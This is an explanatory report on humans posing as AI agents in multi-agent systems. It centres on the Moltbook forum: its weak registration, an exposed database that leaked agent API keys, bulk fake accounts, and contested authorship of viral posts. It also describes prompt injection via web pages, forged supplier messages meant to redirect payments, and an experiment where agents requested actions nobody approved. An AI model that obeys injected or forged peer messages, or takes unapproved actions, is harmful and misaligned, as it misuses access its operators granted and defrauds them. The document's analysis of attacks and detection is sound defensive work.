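# Human infiltration of spaces for AI agents: impersonation, trust between agents, and poisoned messages

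## How agents exchange messages and where a person can get in

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example to search a database, send an email or place an order. Agents often have a memory that lasts from one job to the next. When several agents exchange messages, either to do a task together or because they use the same platform, they form a multi-agent system. Some platforms and channels are agent-only spaces, whose rules admit agents as participants and people only as owners or observers.

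People can still get into these places. An intruder is a person who takes part in an agent-only space or a multi-agent system while passing as an agent. Some intruders only want to post. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that set it up and answers for it. The serious damage starts when another agent accepts an intruder's message as true and acts on it, using access that its operator gave it for other purposes.

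### Where agents meet

The simplest arrangement is a closed team, in which one operator creates every agent, gives each a role such as planner or reviewer, and connects them with a software framework such as AutoGen or MetaGPT. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that members of such a team don't need to check whether another member is an agent, because the operator created them all.

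That guarantee doesn't hold where the operator lets a person take part in the conversation. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, built a group chat in AutoGen with three language-model agents and a fourth participant that passed on whatever a human typed. The system treated messages from the human's channel like messages from the agents. An operator may want such a channel so that someone can answer questions and approve things, but whoever gets control of it can also send messages that the system treats like an agent's.

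A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that gives agents with different owners a common format for messages and task requests, so that they can work together. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, counts more than 150 organisations supporting it. An agent that offers a service publishes an agent card, a file with its name, address and abilities. Another agent finds the card and sends a message. The reply is either a direct answer or a task, which has an identifier and passes through states such as "working" and "completed". Agents are opaque under the protocol, so a caller sees the card and the progress of the task, but not the tools, memory or model that produced the answer. Companies that do not want to open their systems to each other need this, but it also helps an intruder, because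 a person who returns well-formed messages looks from outside like a slow agent.

A2A is easy to confuse with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In Ghumare's summary, MCP covers how an agent uses a tool and A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. An agent will often accept a job over A2A and then call tools over MCP to complete it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

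Open forums and marketplaces require much less for entry. Moltbook is a social network for agents, and on ClawTasks agents hire other agents for cryptocurrency. Xu, Li and colleagues examined platforms of this kind in early 2026 and found none that had a way to verify that its users were agents.

### The path of one message

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that keeps supplier records, matches invoices to orders and schedules payments. The agent receives a peer message, meaning a message from another agent or from something posing as one. The sender claims to be a regular supplier's agent and says that the supplier has changed banks, so the next invoice should be paid into a new account.

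The sender is whatever program opened the connection. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the calling side as "an application or agent" that makes requests for a user or another system, so the specification itself allows a sender that is not an agent. The message travels in an ordinary encrypted web request and consists of a role and one or more parts (here, a few lines of text). A calling agent's message carries the role "user". Google Cloud's *Role*, a reference page for the company's data agents, defines the same label as communication from client to server. The label therefore indicates the message's direction but not whether a human is present.

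The server then checks the sender's identity, if it is set up to do so. The sender's credential, a secret or signed token that a system accepts as proof of identity, travels in the request header, outside the message. The protocol requires a server to authenticate every request according to its declared requirements, but the operator decides what to declare. The sample JavaScript server in Ghumare's guide runs without authentication, which is normal for a tutorial but dangerous in anything copied from one. The protocol also requires servers to check what each caller is allowed to do, but each agent's operator sets the rules.

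Ordinary code then extracts the text from the message and passes it to the language model. In the sample Python server that Ghumare prints, the model receives only this text, and the credential stays in the software that checked it. A developer can add a line that names the verified sender, but the model receives that line as text too, like the rest of the message.

The model's context, meaning everything it works from at that moment, now consists of the operator's instructions, the supplier's record, earlier correspondence and the new message. If the model decides to update the bank details, the agent makes a tool call, which is a structured request to the payment system. The payment system checks the caller and identifies it as the purchasing agent, which is authorized to edit supplier records. The call may contain nothing to show that someone outside the company suggested the change.

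### Instructions and data in one stream

The software around a language model joins text from many sources into a single sequence, and nothing built into that sequence lets the model verify where a passage came from or how much weight it deserves. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends its command and its data separately, so a customer name that looks like a command does no harm. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, trace many attacks to the lack of this separation in the design of language models, which they call instruction boundary collapse. Training can teach a model to favour its operator's instructions, and this often works, but it is a learned tendency and an attacker can look for cases where it fails.

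Prompt injection exploits those cases. An attacker places text in something a model reads, such as a web page, a document or a peer message, so that the model treats it as an instruction. Qiao and colleagues hid a line in a web page and asked an agent to summarise it. Without safeguards, the agent adopted the behaviour specified in the line in 90% of 50 runs. The rate was 100% when they added a list of prohibitions to the agent's own instructions, but 4% when they combined the prohibitions with a fixed procedure for responding. The wording of the operator's instructions can therefore matter a great deal, but the operator is still relying on one piece of text to outweigh another. According to the survey, some analysts expect prompt injection to remain a structural weakness that systems must be designed to withstand.

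The message to the purchasing agent is a false but otherwise ordinary business notice. It contains no hidden command or attempt to override the operator, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would probably not stop it. The survey treats this as a separate weakness, in which an attacker corrupts the evidence an agent acts on without changing its instructions. An agent that believes the notice will send the money to the wrong account, even if it follows its operator faithfully.

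### Four questions about a message

Boots (2026) argues in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* that identity, evidence, correctness and permission "answer different questions". Xu, Li and colleagues also distinguish who a sender is from what it is. A person, a script and an agent can all hold the same valid credential, and a system that checks only the credential cannot tell them apart. A receiving agent, such as the purchasing agent, would therefore need to answer four questions before it changed the record.

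| Question | What could answer it | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent sent this? | A credential or signature | The token belongs to the supplier's account |
| What kind of thing is the sender? | An entity-type check, which tests for a person, a script or an agent | Unknown: a clerk or a thief could be using the token |
| Is the claim supported? | A record that does not depend on the sender | A call to the supplier on the number already on file |
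| Does the sender have authority to ask? | The receiving company's own rules | A supplier may report a new account; the finance department approves it |

Authority here means the permission that a sender has to request an action. Neither a proven identity nor a true statement confers it.

Deception works by getting the receiver to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. The purchasing agent accepts the bank details because the token is valid, but someone may have stolen the token, or the supplier's real agent may be passing on a lie it was told. Similarly, a receiver becomes less cautious when the sender passes a test that only an AI agent could pass, even though the test doesn't establish which agent it is or whom it works for. The same mistake can lead a receiver to reject a legitimate message, since the notice isn't fraudulent just because a clerk at the supplier typed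 it by hand.

It is harder to notice when a true claim is mistaken for authority to act. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks. The claim is true and the sender is genuine, but the manufacturer's rules require someone in finance to approve the change before the record is updated. In an example from Boots, a service truthfully identifies itself as registered but falsely implies that registration entitles it to approve a publication.

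Boots also reports an experiment showing that an agent can judge the evidence correctly and request an unapproved action in the same answer. Twelve agents, all running the small open model Qwen3-4B, prepared briefs about events and resources. In 70 qualifying runs with no attacker present, every network met the standard for handling evidence, but only 38 met the combined standard for doing the whole task safely. A later test followed a misleading report and its correction. All 30 of the coordinating agents that kept their earlier dialogue reached a properly supported decision about the facts, then requested an action that nobody had approved. Stronger models may do much better, so these rates are a poor guide to commercial systems.

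The problem of borrowed permission is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it would also write debugging output to any file a user named. When one user named the billing file, which was in that directory, the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate the permissions meant for its own work from those it was using for the user. A program that someone induces to misuse its authority in this way is called a confused deputy. The purchasing agent is in the same position, except that an intruder can now make the request in ordinary English.

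### What an intruder wants and starts with

An intruder on a forum may want attention, or may want to plant a false belief among agents that will carry it elsewhere. An intruder who targets a purchasing agent wants money, and one who targets an agent with access to files or customer records wants the secrets in them. Xu, Li and colleagues add the aim of sabotage, where the intruder disrupts how agents hand tasks to each other.

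Many intruders need little access to begin. Agent cards are normally public so that new callers can find the service. A card lists the agent's abilities, its address and the type of credential it expects, so an intruder can study a target before sending it anything. An open forum may let anyone register. Better-placed intruders hold a genuine credential, either stolen or obtained honestly as a supplier or employee. Others never contact the target, but write in a page or shared document that it will later read.

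Once inside, one way a person can take part is by typing messages by hand. This allows improvisation, and a patient person can keep up a false character through a long exchange, but humans are slow, and an outside observer can measure their speed.

A script posts prepared text as fast as the platform allows, but it is less flexible than an agent. In the scheme of Xu, Li and colleagues, an agent can act, reason about what it reads and retain information between rounds, all at machine speed, while a script lacks at least one of these abilities. A program that only forwards messages to a language model and returns the answers still counts as a script, because it reasons but cannot act.

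The intruder can also steer a real agent, by setting one up or taking one over and giving it a goal. This participant will pass an accurate entity-type check because it is an agent. The case is less clearly infiltration, since the person is now an operator with a concealed purpose, and every operator tells an agent what to do. Boots counts an attack as agent-to-agent only if the sending agent composes or adapts the misleading message for its recipient, and treats software that only passes on a person's words as a delivery mechanism. This distinction matters for research on what agents do to each other, but makes little difference to the manufacturer whose payment was misdirected.

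Scripts and steered agents also make it easy for one person to pose as several participants at once. In a Sybil attack, one party forges many identities. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such an attack is always possible, except under assumptions that no large network meets. For instance, a network could make every newcomer solve a computational puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could still present ten identities. If the puzzles do not all arrive at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same machine to present any number of identities. If the purchasing agent asks two other agents on an open network whether the supplier has really changed banks, both may belong to the person who sent the notice.

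## How people took part in Moltbook as agents

Moltbook is the best documented case of people entering an agent-only space. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026 as a forum like Reddit, where agents could post, comment and vote while people watched. Many of its members ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent on its owner's computer and can connect it to files and messaging apps. Schlicht said that an AI assistant had written all the site's code.

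### How an agent joined

In Moltbook's first days, its home page listed three steps for joining. The owner (Moltbook's word for an agent's operator) sent the agent a link to a file of instructions, the agent signed up and sent back a claim link, and the owner posted on X to prove ownership. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, preserved a screenshot of the page.

Under an early version of Moltbook's instruction file, an agent registered by sending the site a name and a short description. The site returned the claim link, a verification code and an API key, which the agent needed for every later request. The agent became active once its owner posted the code on X. In a later version, the owner had to confirm an email address first.

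Both checks concern the owner, and neither tests whether the thing that signed up is an agent. The X check also doesn't establish that whoever runs the X account wants the link. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tested the site's security in its first week, demonstrated this with Grok, xAI's chatbot that answers people on X. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), an article for The Verge, describes how he tricked Grok into posting the verification phrase. The check worked as designed, since Grok's account really had posted the phrase, and O'Reilly could claim a verified Moltbook account, which he named Grok-1.

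After joining, an OpenClaw agent could take part without further prompting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a cycle, typically four hours or more, in which the agent woke up, read the site, decided whether to post or comment, and went dormant again.

According to Field, Moltbook grew from more than 30,000 agents on Friday 30 January to more than 1.5 million by the following Monday. Accounts debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Some of the most alarming posts proposed a language or private channel that people could not read. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared one of these posts and praised the site extravagantly, but soon called it a "dumpster fire", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*.

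### Posting by hand, by instruction and in bulk

A person could post as an agent without using a language model at all. The instruction file told agents which web address to contact and what to put in the request, and anyone could read the file and send the same request with an ordinary command-line tool. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, which examined the site in its first week, Moltbook had no way to tell an AI from a person with a script. According to Wikipedia, the Wired journalist Reece Rogers got in by copying the commands meant for agents and then posted directly. The server receives a valid key and some text, and as O'Reilly told Field, "who knows what generated it before it got there".

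Other people used a real agent and told it what to post. An owner could set a topic, dictate the exact words, or write a personality into the agent's settings and leave it to run. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* collects screenshots of users showing they could make their agents post whatever they wanted. The research laboratory Simula singled out the accounts "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators on the site. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Michael Riegler attributes their behavior to human instructions.

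This second group may not have been intruders at all. In *Meta acquires Moltbook*, a Hacker News discussion started by mmayberry, one user described chatting with an agent, letting it post about their conversations, and hearing back what other agents said in response. This user saw that as the whole point of the site. Others replied that Moltbook had advertised itself as a place where agents talk and people observe, so a striking post was misleading if an owner had asked for it. Readers needed to know how specific the owner's instructions were to judge such a post, but Moltbook didn't display that information.

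Bulk registration took a little more effort. The site had no rate limit, a cap on how many requests one source can make in a given time. Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. According to *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), he said he could do this in minutes. Moltbook was advertising about 1.5 million agents at the time. If that count included Nagli's test accounts, they made up about two thirds of it.

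Wiz found about 17,000 owners in the database, or one for every 88 agents. That average is a poor guide to what a typical owner did. It would fall to about 29 without Nagli's million agents, and some accounts may have had no owner, because an agent received its key before anyone claimed it. Wiz also described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The figures support the claim about fleets, but they don't show how many posts people wrote or dictated.

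Most registered accounts seem to have been silent. Li collected everything he could from two weeks of activity and found posts or comments from 55,932 agents. Four accounts that posted in close coordination produced 32% of the comments. A person who wants to influence what other agents read therefore gains more from a few very active accounts than from a million silent ones, although silent accounts could still make the crowd look larger.

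Moltbook also allowed each person only one agent. Researchers at the security company Zenity later tested this rule and found it trivial to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. They opened several accounts, generated posts from templates and had the accounts upvote each other to gain early visibility. This was a small Sybil attack, and nothing in the registration process made the extra identities hard to create.

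### The open database

The remaining route let a person post as somebody else's agent. Moltbook kept its accounts, posts and messages in Supabase, a hosted database service that a website can contact directly from a visitor's browser. The browser does this with a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Supabase intends the key to be public, since it does little more than identify the database.

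Access rules inside the database, known as row-level security, are supposed to provide the protection. They determine who may read or change each row in a table. A forum would normally let everyone read a post, let only the author edit it, and block outsiders from the table of credentials. Moltbook had not set up these rules, so anyone who sent a request with the public key got the same access as an administrator.

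O'Reilly and Wiz found the problem independently. O'Reilly showed it to the news site 404 Media, which made it public in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media also did its own check of the exposure and demonstrated it with O'Reilly's permission.

Wiz found that the database exposed about 1.5 million API keys, one for each registered agent. An outsider with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent, including the best-known agents with the highest scores. The same records held the codes that owners used to claim their agents. Wiz could also read about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of those conversations, agents had sent each other working credentials for other companies' services, such as OpenAI,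 in plain text, so the forum's missing rules also exposed accounts on those services.

The repairs took about three hours, and the first one was incomplete. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and by 23:29 Moltbook had blocked access to the tables that held agents' keys and owners' details. Private messages stayed exposed until 00:13. At 00:31 Wiz discovered that anyone could still change any post, and confirmed it by replacing the text of a live post with a harmless notice. Moltbook blocked such changes at 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses of people who had asked for early access to a new product, and Moltbook secured these by 01:00.

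A person with a stolen key could add new posts under an agent's name, but a person with write access could alter a post the agent had published days before, without needing its key. Agents that returned to the thread would then read the new words under a name they already had reason to trust. The impersonated agent's owner might never notice, since the account would show no new activity.

Closing the database did not cancel keys that people had already copied. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and when it restarted on 3 February it had reset every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li dates the shutdown to 31 January in one passage and 1 February in another, and the second date fits a 44-hour outage better.

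An outsider could have used the keys to impersonate agents before the repair, but Wiz named nobody who had. It also raised the integrity of posts, votes and scores during the exposure as an open question. That question is hard to settle afterwards because a post made with a stolen key looks the same in the database as one by the agent that owns the key.

### Who wrote the famous posts

People could have written anything on Moltbook, but the evidence that they wrote the posts that made it famous is weaker and differs from post to post.

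In the clearest cases, people showed how they had done it. Rogers described his own posts, and O'Reilly demonstrated his control of Grok-1. The Daily Dot also covers a user who showed on X how he had got his bot to publish a plan to overthrow humanity by asking for one.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, took the three most widely shared screenshots of the posts about secret communication and looked for the original posts and the agents' owners. In a message that 9to5Mac reproduces, he reported that two of the agents belonged to people who were marketing messaging apps for AI, and that the third post did not exist. Reason (2026) reports only that the third post may never have existed.

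The link to the messaging apps is good evidence of a motive but weaker evidence of authorship, since the owner might have typed the post, asked the agent to promote the app, or done neither. An agent that regularly helps build a messaging app has that app in its memory and might bring up private messaging without being asked. Stewart partly allowed for these possibilities. He told Field that people seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts, and he told Huamani that the site probably held a mixture of human text, AI text, and AI text on a topic chosen by a person.

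The post that Karpathy had shared called for private spaces where people could not watch. Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's statement that the post "was written by a human pretending to be a bot", wording that MIT Technology Review later edited. The post may be one of the three that Stewart examined, so MIT Technology Review's report and Stewart's shouldn't count as independent confirmation without more detail.

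The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that a person exploited the open database to publish the secret-language post under an agent's credentials. This claim remains unproven. The article names no researcher who established it, and Stewart's findings don't support it either, because an owner who wants to advertise an app can post through their own agent without stealing a key.

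Researchers who studied the whole site disagreed about whether authorship could be determined. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how narratives spread online, analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called the line between human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous", in Li's summary. Li objected that the timing of posts could separate many of the accounts, and found no viral theme that clearly began with an agent running on its own schedule. However, an autonomous agent could still have started one of these themes if it posted at irregular times for a reason other than human involvement.

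The strangeness of a post does little to show whether an agent or a person wrote it. The blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent to Moltbook and found that its posts read much like the others, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Claude, the Anthropic model behind many of the agents, also has a documented tendency to drift towards the subject of consciousness when copies of it talk to each other. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that these models were trained on a great deal of Reddit and science fiction, so an agent told to post on a forum for AIs will write something that resembles both. A person imitating an agent would probably aim for the same style.

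### Meta's purchase and the registry

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Moltbook (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). It did not disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's advanced AI division.

The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a post in which Vishal Shah of Meta explained Meta's interest in Moltbook. Shah credited the Moltbook team with giving agents a way to verify their identity and establishing "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

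The publicly known checks were modest by comparison. Willison observed in the Hacker News discussion that Moltbook verified an X account and an email address, and he doubted that this amounted to a registry worth buying. By then the site had also announced a puzzle meant to admit only agents, a lobster-themed maths problem in garbled text. Users in the same discussion noted that a person could give the puzzle to any chatbot and then post whatever they liked, or simply tell their own agent what to write. One user could read the garbled question without help. Meta may have seen or planned stronger checks, but the ones in use did not show that an agent had written a post.

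Linking an agent to its owner is still useful. Moltbook displayed owners' X accounts on agents' profiles, which made it possible to connect two of the viral posts to people selling messaging apps. Readers can use the link to find out whom to ask about an agent's behaviour, provided that the X account belongs to a real and identifiable person. But the link identifies the wrong person if somebody else has the agent's key, which anyone could have obtained during the exposure. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, lists four possibilities for an account on the site: a genuine agent, a hijacked agent, a script or a human being. An owner's name could appear on the profile of any of them.

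Moltbook has said that it improved its security after launch, and Meta let existing users stay on the platform temporarily. Little information is available about its condition since then. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, but these are cumulative totals and don't show how busy the site is now. A rival platform that launched the same month still presented itself as an alternative to "Moltbook (Meta)", according to ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026). There seems to have been no public announcement of a closure or relaunch.

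## Telling people from agents by timing and by tests

An owner's name on a Moltbook profile doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote a given post. Researchers have tried to tell from when an account posts, and platforms have tried entry tests that an agent should pass and a person should fail. Both methods can give fair evidence that a program is involved, but they reveal much less about who chose the words.

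### Scoring the gaps between posts

Li's method relies on the schedule that OpenClaw agents follow. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts each time leaves roughly equal gaps between its posts. If a person also prompts the agent to post at irregular times, the gaps become uneven. Li measures this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Because of the division, an account that posts every four hours and one that posts daily get the same score if their gaps vary by the same proportion.

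Suppose an account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours between six posts. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, which gives a score of 0.04. Another account leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 9, 0.3 and 10.4 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.7 hours and the score is 1.17. Posts that arrive at random moments, at a steady average rate, would score about 1.

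Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a score above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. He left out comments because an agent may comment in reaction to something that has just happened. He scored the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, and classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

Another 46,094 accounts, or 82% of those he collected, had posted too little to score. The method therefore can't identify an intruder who posts once or twice and leaves.

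### Ordinary reasons for uneven gaps

A low score is good evidence that a program controls the posting times. *Autoreflection* (2026), which examines three early Moltbook agents, accepts this part of Li's argument, since a person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. It rejects the inference that uneven gaps prove a human author. An agent may run outside its schedule because somebody mentioned it, or because the site refused a request and the agent tried again later. The owner's laptop may have been off. An agent may also run on schedule and decide not to post.

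An agent can fall out of Li's autonomous class just by skipping posts. If an agent wakes on a perfect schedule and posts with probability p at each wake-up, independently of the others, its long-run score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time therefore scores 0.71. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups.

Changes at Moltbook also affected the gaps. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used archived copies of the site's instruction files to find that Moltbook shortened the time between check-ins from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data. The 44-hour shutdown after the database breach fell in the same two weeks. The only gaps Li mentions removing are those shorter than one second, so the shutdown apparently counts as a gap for every account that posted both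 before and after it.

The table applies Li's formula to four invented accounts. No person prompts any of the three agents in it.

| What happens | Score | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time | 0.71 | In between |
| An agent leaves 40 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| An agent leaves 20 gaps of four hours, then 100 of half an hour | 1.20 | Human-influenced |
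| A timer publishes a person's prepared posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |

Li recognises that an operator could imitate an agent's schedule, but he argues that this would take sustained effort. The timers included in ordinary operating systems remove most of that effort. An agent can also keep a perfect schedule while posting on a topic its owner chose.

Li's posting rates are also hard to reconcile with a four-hour cycle. The accounts he classed as autonomous published a median of 11.3 posts a day, against 5.0 for the human-influenced ones. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time makes only six posts a day. Some of these accounts may have been agents on the new half-hour schedule, and others may have been scripts with their own timers, since either could produce a low score.

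### The shutdown as a check on the method

Li had no set of posts with known authors, so he looked for other evidence that his classes were meaningful. He searched the posts for promotional language, signs that an agent was completing an assigned task, and exaggerated talk about being an AI. He also examined the owners' X accounts, many of which had no followers. Neither the content of the posts nor the owners' accounts had a significant association with timing. Each association was 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

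Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human influence. This is possible, since an owner can have an agent advertise a product on a regular schedule. But the same result would appear if timing had little to do with human influence, so the result doesn't support the method.

That left the shutdown as the main validation. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after Moltbook restarted, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall (a figure that differs from the 54.8% in Li's main results). Li reads this as confirmation, arguing that accounts under human control returned first. However, Moltbook had reset every key, so each agent needed its owner to log it in again, no matter how independently it wrote. A quick return is therefore evidence that the owner was attentive, but not that the owner writes the posts.

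Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous in the days just after the restart. He explains that scheduled agents came back before human operators because they needed no manual reconfiguration. This conflicts with his claim that human-controlled accounts returned first, and with the reset of the keys.

Li's scoring method may also have produced much of the 87.7%. An account that posted before the shutdown and returned straight after it has a gap of at least 44 hours between posts, while an account that joined later does not. As the table shows, one such gap can push a perfectly regular agent above 1.0. If most of the accounts in those first six hours were returning, they would tend to look irregular whether people or agents wrote their posts. Li published his code and processed data, so other researchers could drop the shutdown gap and recalculate.

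An account's classification also depends on how long it is observed. Li classed 9.2% of accounts as autonomous for 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February, but 15.3% over the whole fortnight. He attributes part of the difference to accounts that look regular for a few days but irregular over two weeks. The shutdown and the new check-in interval could also make accounts look irregular over the longer period, because a short window is less likely to include either. The 15.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many accounts ran without human prompting.

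Li's conclusions about Moltbook's viral themes rest on the same measures. He labelled a theme as probably human-seeded if the first account to post about it scored above 1.0, or if the theme's share of posts fell by more than half after the restart. He applied the label to posts against humanity because their share fell from 0.43% to 0.06%, although the account that started the theme scored 0.88. Such a decline could mean that owners had stopped prompting their agents, but it could also mean that a fad had passed or that new accounts with other interests had joined.

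### Irregular accounts that are plainly automated

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected Moltbook activity over 40 days. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end, they classed 99 as irregular. Yet the busiest account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and about a quarter of all the gaps across the 100 accounts were shorter than a second, which is faster than anyone types. These accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by quiet periods, which produces a high coefficient of variation without any human prompting.

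This finding undermines the inference from irregular timing to a human author, but it doesn't directly contradict Li's percentages, because the two papers measure different activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues count both posts and comments, and call an account irregular if it scores 0.7 or more. Li counts only posts and sets his threshold at 1.0. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, publishes one post and then adds nine comments at one-minute intervals. Its score is 0 if only posts count, but about 2.9 if comments count too.

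Li's data contain a similar case, a group of 118 posts with identical text promoting an exchange of upvotes. All of them came from accounts in his most irregular class, and he treats them as human-influenced spam. A person may well have wanted those posts on the site, but a script is at least as likely to have sent them as someone posting by hand.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) interprets bursts of posts in the opposite way to Li, as a sign of automation. In the marketplace it studies, where agents pay people to do tasks, one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Because people can use an agent's key directly, the study also looks for reused templates and for callback addresses, which programs give a site so that it can send them results automatically. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) likewise treat very high volume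 on Moltbook as evidence of automation. The busiest account in their study averaged one post every 3.4 minutes for 15 days. They add that they can't verify that all the accounts are non-human.

Timing is more convincing when it links several accounts. The four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments in Li's early data often commented on the same post, with a median gap of 12 seconds between them. Nearly all of their dated comments fell on a single day. Li infers that one person controlled all four. He acknowledges that their comments were more varied than usual, which is evidence against a single operator, but independent agents would be unlikely to keep commenting within seconds of each other across 877 posts.

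In this case Li takes precise timing as a sign of a person running a script, but in his main analysis he takes it as a sign of an autonomous agent. Either reading can be right, since scripts and agents can both run on a schedule. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets that adopts Li's measure, treats regular timing only as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior".

Li suggests that platforms could use timing as a first line of detection. But a platform that removed every account scoring above 1.0 would also remove many agents whose owners had turned off a laptop or whose instructions had changed. An intruder who knew the rule could also avoid removal by posting on a timer.

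### Puzzles that any script can solve

A platform can instead test participants before it admits them. Websites use CAPTCHAs, tasks that people find easy and programs find hard, to keep programs out. A reverse CAPTCHA is meant to keep people out and let programs in. Moltbook's lobster-themed maths problem is one example, and Xu and colleagues, whose aCAPTCHA test is described below, review five others. The tasks in those five include decoding text, listing prime numbers and writing a passage whose character codes add up to a given total. Some require a hash, a short string that a fixed formula derives from any piece of text.

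A person can't work out a hash by hand in a few seconds, but a short program can do it almost at once, because the formula is public and many programming languages include it. Xu and colleagues estimate that ten lines of code would solve each of these puzzles. An intruder can run such a program, pass the test and then post by hand. Passing shows only that the applicant has access to a computer program, as does anyone who can reach the site.

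One of the five projects hides the calculation inside instructions in ordinary language, so the applicant has to understand them before running any code. This stops the simplest scripts, but a person can read the instructions if the time limit is long enough, or paste them into a chatbot if it isn't.

### Three reading tasks against the clock

Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA to keep out both people and scripts. They chose reading as the task because it requires understanding as well as calculation, and because they could estimate how long a person would take. Knowledge quizzes and hard mathematics were less suitable because people differ so much in what they know that it is hard to set a minimum human time.

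The applicant receives a dense technical report, for example on a series of enzyme tests, and a question with a short answer such as a name or a number. A second report builds on the first but refers to its findings only indirectly, so the applicant has to remember the earlier answer. A third report depends on both. The model that wrote the reports was instructed to describe all the candidate answers in similarly positive terms, scatter the relevant facts, and include an early conclusion that later text overturns. These features make the answer harder to find by keyword search. The applicant has 15 seconds for each round, not counting network delay, and a wrong or late answer ends the session.

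The team tried the system on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a plain description of the task and the server's address, but no special software. Over 20 sessions, the agent took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. In 18 of the 20, the slowest round took no more than 15 seconds.

The figure of 18 sessions measures only speed, so some of those sessions may have failed because of wrong answers. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the server recorded only 47 because, according to the paper, wrong answers ended some sessions early. If the server recorded the failed rounds, each interrupted session lost at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions ended early and at most 13 of the 20 passed. A site using this version would then have turned away at least a third of the attempts by a capable agent, though newer models may do better.

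The case for excluding people rests on how long a person would need. The reports averaged 682 tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, each about three quarters of an English word. Xu and colleagues add the time to read the report, make one decision and type an answer of ten tokens:

682/5.0 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 148 seconds

The formula assumes that a person reads 5 tokens a second, takes 0.35 seconds to decide and types 0.9 tokens a second. These values come from published research on reading, reaction times and typing. The team simulated 500 human attempts instead of testing real people. With time added for comprehension and reasoning, the median simulated attempt took about 250 seconds.

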